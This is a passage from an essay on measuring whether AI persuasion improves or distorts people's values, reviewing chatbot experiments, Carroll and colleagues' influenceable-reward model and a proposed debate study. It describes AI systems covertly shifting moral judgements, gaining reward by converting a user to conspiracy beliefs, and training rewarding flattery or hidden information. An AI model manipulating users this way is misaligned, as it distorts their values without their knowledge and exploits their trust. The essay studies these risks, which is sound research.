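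The other experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used the chatbot that hid which way it was trying to move people's ratings. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were from 1 to 9. One event was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to raise a low rating or lower a high one. In the other four, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as a preference for cats or dogs.

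Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of the events that people hadn't discussed hardly changed. People found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers conclude that people hadn't noticed the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since it isn't clear what it means to find a chat about pets convincing.

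The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to drift anyway through regression to the mean. For example, someone who gives an 8 in a harsh mood will probably give a rating closer to their usual one next time. The average rating of undiscussed events began near the middle, so it couldn't reveal this drift. The researchers therefore compared discussed and undiscussed events whose ratings had started on the same side of the midpoint. Only the ratings of discussed events changed significantly over the five minutes, so regression is unlikely to explain the immediate effect.

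The lasting effect is less certain. By the follow-up, high ratings of undiscussed events had also fallen (p = 0.005), while high ratings of discussed events had stayed where the chatbot left them. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, so some of the two-week change would probably have happened without any persuasion. Only 47 people returned, and only 26 of them had any low ratings for the chatbot to raise.

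Neither experiment gave the chatbot an opponent, which might have kept people closer to their original views.

### Measuring distorted value judgements

In ordinary use, nobody tells a chatbot which way to influence people's views, so researchers need another way to recognise harmful influence. Sharma and colleagues call a value judgement distorted when it doesn't fit the person's own deeper values, whether or not those values are right. In their example, someone who cares about a forest is swayed by pressure from an AI assistant without noticing it, and comes to think that economic needs should override protecting the forest.

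A transcript rarely shows what a person deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's value judgements, on a scale from none to severe. In a mild case, a user might ask once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates and get a firm yes. In a severe case, the user treats the assistant's moral judgement as better than their own. An AI model rated the conversations, and in a test over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distortion. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts and seldom pushed back.

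The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually happened. A case counted only if a user adopted a value because of the assistant's influence and later expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, because of that influence. Their instructions exclude "genuine moral learning", in which someone thinks over a new view and feels it represents their values. They found no cases. They warn that people may have regretted a change without returning to say so, or never noticed they had changed.

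Their results for factual beliefs suggest this gap could be serious. In about one conversation in 2,000, a user adopted or deepened a false belief, and most of these users kept believing it. The researchers could recognise those cases because the beliefs were false, however the user felt about them, but they could recognise a bad change in values only if the user came to regret it. If people regret bad values as rarely as they regret false beliefs, the method would miss most of the damage. For example, if an assistant persuaded an official to lower w from 0.5 to 0.3 and the official was pleased with the result, the official could appear to have learned something.

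### Persistence

Lyu and colleagues take the changes that remained after two weeks as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments instead of agreeing out of politeness. That may be right, but people can absorb bad arguments too. When rules and outcomes conflicted, the two chatbots favoured opposite answers, and two weeks later people still leaned towards the answer favoured by the chatbot they had been randomly assigned.

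Suppose two officials start with a weight of w = 0.5. One talks to a chatbot that favours equal treatment and moves to 0.7, while the other talks to a chatbot that favours local loyalty and moves to 0.3. If both still hold their new weights a year later, at most one of them has moved closer to the right weight, and neither has if the right weight is 0.5.

A change that fades isn't necessarily a bad one either. The official might accept a sound argument for a weight of 0.7, then slip back to 0.5 because everyone else in the department uses it. Persistence is a better measure of how much is at stake than of whether the change was an improvement, since a mistaken weight that lasts for years will affect every budget the official sets in that time.

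### Later endorsement

Asking people later whether they are glad they changed leaves the judgement to them, which appeals to anyone worried about paternalism. But, as supporters of fixed values warn, people answer with the values they have after the persuasion. An official whom a debater has moved from 0.5 to 0.3 will be even happier with Programme A than before, and one moved to 1 will be happy with Programme B.

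Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Designers usually train an AI system to maximise the total of a reward R(s, a, s′), which scores the step from situation s to s′ when the system takes action a. This assumes that the person whose preferences the reward represents always scores things the same way. Carroll and colleagues instead write R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their values, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change θ. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times, so someone has to decide which scores count.

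In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't believe in them. He would score the first showing at −100, but it would make him a believer, and he would then score each further showing at 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so with three or more steps the system gets the highest total by converting him. Bob would then endorse the change, although he would have rejected it beforehand.

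Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which scores should count. The table applies each of them to the funding case.

| Name | Whose values score the outcome | Difficulty in the funding case |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The official's, as they are at each moment | It can pay to change the official early and collect higher scores later |
| Final reward | The official's at the end | Any persuasion that leaves the official satisfied is acceptable |
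| Initial reward | The official's at the start | 0.5 stays in force even if the official comes to reject it |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the official would have had at each moment without AI | It gives up on improvements the official wouldn't have reached alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The official's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | It excludes every value argument that works |
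| Myopic reward | The official's now, looking only one step ahead | A quick trick can still pay if its costs come later |
| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the official could become | One dissenting self can block any change |

A fixed-values rule is close to the initial reward. Under an open-values rule, the official gives the verdict after the debaters have finished persuading them, so that rule is close to the final reward. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a response after reading it, so the training can reward flattery or hiding information.

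Relying on a person's earlier values doesn't always prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI system that serves his initial values would push him into poetry, and would keep pushing even after he came to hate it.

The last method in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence without defining it. It permits a course of action only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as having no AI system. Without AI, the official would fund A. Changing the official's w to 0.7 so that they fund B fails the test, because the self with w = 0.5 values B at 25 less than A. A new Programme D that saved 100 people at home and 20 in the next region would pass, but funding it wouldn't require anyone to change their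 values.

Even D could fail if the debaters were persuasive enough. The method counts every self that the AI system could bring about, so if a debater could make the official hate outsiders and give their lives negative value, the resulting self would veto saving the 20. The more persuasive the system, the more such vetoes are possible. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight methods either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

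The mathematics can't determine which influence is good, because the same numbers can fit very different changes. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who dreads his first swimming lessons and then loves to swim. Most people would welcome that change but object to the one involving conspiracy theories, so they must be judging something the scores leave out, such as how the change came about.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems represent why people hold their values as well as what they prefer, because in a list of preferences the rejection of slavery looks like any other change of taste. The paper suggests that one sign of improvement is that the person who holds the new value sees it as correcting an error or omission in the old one.

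This works well if the official's 0.5 rests on a predecessor's false belief about the neighbouring hospitals. It also counts against a change prompted by the photograph of the pretty child, because the photograph corrects nothing. But B's debater can say that 0.5 leaves out the equal worth of outsiders, and A's debater can say that 1 leaves out what officials owe to local taxpayers. Whichever debater persuades the official will also have convinced the official that its argument repaired an omission.

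To reduce this problem, the official could write down, before meeting the debaters, which kinds of reasons should change their mind, such as learning that a belief was false, and which shouldn't, such as flattery or a moving photograph. Afterwards, somebody who hasn't seen the verdict could check the transcript against the list. The list would express what the official wants to happen to their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express this, and they suggest adding one. But the list might exclude a good argument of a kind the official had never thought of.

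### Corrupted values and gut reactions

An AI system built only to help people could still damage their values. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has worried about this for years, compares people to image classifiers. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly can still fail on one that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Dai suspects that human values also work sensibly only in familiar conditions. A helpful system might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt. Or, while searching for a good moral argument, it might find a wrong one that was almost impossible to resist, as Yudkowsky also feared.

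He also expects manipulation to be easier to learn than protection against it. A developer can measure whether a system has made people accept a value, and train it to do so more often. But training a system to protect people would require a measure that distinguishes manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has one. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. He thinks this could take several decades.

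Dai once described moral reflection as one of people's built-in safety mechanisms. The contrary view is that reflection is dangerous because it can lead almost anywhere, and that gut reactions keep it in check. If someone constructs a theory on which killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, their horror at the idea is the best evidence that the theory has gone wrong. On this view, an official should be more suspicious of a new weight the longer the argument that led to it.

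The reply is that gut reactions developed in a narrow range of situations and may be useless outside it. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious. Few people have a reliable instinct about whether they may switch the game off, or whether saving a copy first would make a difference. Leaving it running forever isn't safe either, since that could use resources that might do more good elsewhere.

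The two views are compatible if reflection and instinct each check the other. When reflection and instinct conflict, the person has a reason to slow down but doesn't yet know which is wrong. The check fails when both are wrong in the same way, as when someone reasons their way to what they already wanted to believe.

### Consistency with other commitments

If a debate has improved the official's values, their new weight should fit better with judgements the debaters never mentioned. Suppose three past decisions the official still stands by imply that w is at least 0.75, at least 0.6, and at most 0.8. A weight of 0.5 conflicts with two of these and a weight of 1 conflicts with one, but any weight from 0.75 to 0.8 fits all three. A debate that moved the official from 0.5 to 0.78 would remove both conflicts.

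To use this as a test, researchers would have to collect the three decisions before the debate and hide them from the debaters. Otherwise A's debater could persuade the official that the first two decisions were wrong, and 0.5 would then look consistent too.

The Hong Kong experiment includes a rough check of this kind, because people also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Someone who really thinks an act is less wrong might want less punishment for it. But when the chatbot made people more lenient about an act, their punishment ratings didn't change significantly. When it made them stricter, these ratings rose significantly only at the follow-up. The researchers point out that they told the chatbot to target immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists treat the two as separate responses. Another possibility is that the conversations changed people's immorality ratings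 without much changing what they thought of the acts.

In the policy experiment, people's rule scores did affect judgements that the chatbot hadn't discussed, but this doesn't show that their views had become more consistent. Lyu and colleagues described every policy as new. They could check for consistency by telling half of the participants that vaccination was already mandatory and asking whether to repeal the requirement. If the rule-based chatbot made people oppose both adopting the requirement and repealing it, the chatbot would have increased their attachment to whatever arrangements already existed.

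Consistency also can't expose an official who undervalues outsiders in every decision.

### Convergence from opposite starting points

Suppose officials who start at 0.5 and officials who start at 1 all finish near 0.8 after hearing the same debate. Their starting points would then have had little influence on where they ended up, as one would expect if the arguments supported a particular answer.

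But the Hong Kong chatbot made people's ratings converge without supporting any answer. Among the 26 people who had both low and high ratings for it to change, the average gap between their low and high ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3 over two weeks. The gap shrank because the chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle whatever the event was, though regression to the mean may also have contributed.

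People may also converge by splitting the difference. An official who hears one debater argue for 0.5 and another for 1 may settle on 0.75 because it seems fair to both. Researchers could detect this by changing the positions the debaters defend. If one pair of debaters argues for 0.2 and 0.6 and another pair argues for 0.6 and 1, judges who split the difference will finish near 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Judges who respond to the strength of the arguments should finish closer together.

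Even then, judges could converge on a mistake they all find attractive, as a jury from a single region might. It would also be hard to interpret if they didn't converge. If Joyce is right that the values people end up with depend on the desires they started with, two officials could both improve by their own standards and still disagree.

### Swapping the persuaders

A debate might raise the official's weight because the case for raising it is stronger, or because the system making that case is more skilful. Researchers can separate these explanations by having two systems, X and Y, swap sides. Suppose judges raise w by an average of 0.15 when X argues for B and Y argues for A, and lower it by 0.05 when the systems swap sides. The average of the two results, a rise of 0.05, doesn't depend on which system argues for B. Half the difference between them, 0.10, is the advantage of having X on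 one's side.

The two systems should be different models. Several of the debate experiments used two copies of the same model, so the debaters were equally skilled in general, but swapping them changes nothing. A model may also argue better for the side it favours, as Carro and colleagues found in an experiment with moral dilemmas. If both copies leaned towards equal treatment, B would have an advantage that looked like a stronger case. Using models with opposite leanings would make this easier to detect.

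Swapping still can't remove an advantage that comes from the judges. If people are easily moved by photographs of children, and most of the patients in the next region are children, either system will do better when it argues for B. The rise of 0.05 would include this effect as well as any effect of good arguments.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies had judges who initially disagreed on a moral question hear two opposing persuaders, and then followed up with the judges weeks later. An experiment that did could apply several of the tests together.

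The researchers would ask people twice, a week apart, how much weight they give outsiders' lives, before any debate. They would use the first answer to sort people into low and high groups, and measure change from the second. Most of the regression to the mean would then happen before the debates began, which avoids the main difficulty in the Hong Kong study.

They would then randomly assign the people in each group to five conditions. In the first, X would argue for a higher weight and Y for a lower one, and in the second they would swap sides. The third and fourth would each have a single persuader, arguing for a higher weight in one and a lower weight in the other, to show how much difference an opponent makes. The fifth would give people only the facts. Everyone would state their weight again immediately afterwards, two weeks later, and after several months. They would also answer related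 questions that no debater had mentioned, such as how to divide flood relief between regions. Because the changes might last, the researchers should tell people beforehand that the conversation could alter their values.

This would need far more people than the earlier experiments, partly because an opponent would probably make the effects smaller. It takes about 250 people in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two conditions. Five conditions and two starting groups would therefore require about 2,500 people.

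As in Irving and Askell's résumé test, the researchers could add questions on which almost everyone accepts the same standard. For example, they could show judges pairs of patients with the same medical needs but different photographs, and measure how often the judges gave attractive patients priority before and after a debate. They could then estimate how often debate corrects or worsens a judgement, and therefore its break-even point. If the debates made judges favour attractive patients more, nobody should trust the same debates' effect on w.

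The most encouraging result would be for people in both starting groups to move towards a similar weight regardless of which system argued for it, keep that weight for months, and give more consistent answers to the questions that weren't discussed. A difference in the debaters' skill couldn't explain this result, though a bias shared by all the judges could still explain some of it.

If the two-sided debates hardly changed the judges' weights while the single persuaders changed them a lot, an opponent would protect judges against one-sided persuasion. An open-values rule would then be less dangerous than its critics fear, but also less useful for correcting an official whose weight of 0.5 is wrong. If the weights rose when X argued for B and fell when Y did, the official's new values would depend mainly on which model argued for which side.
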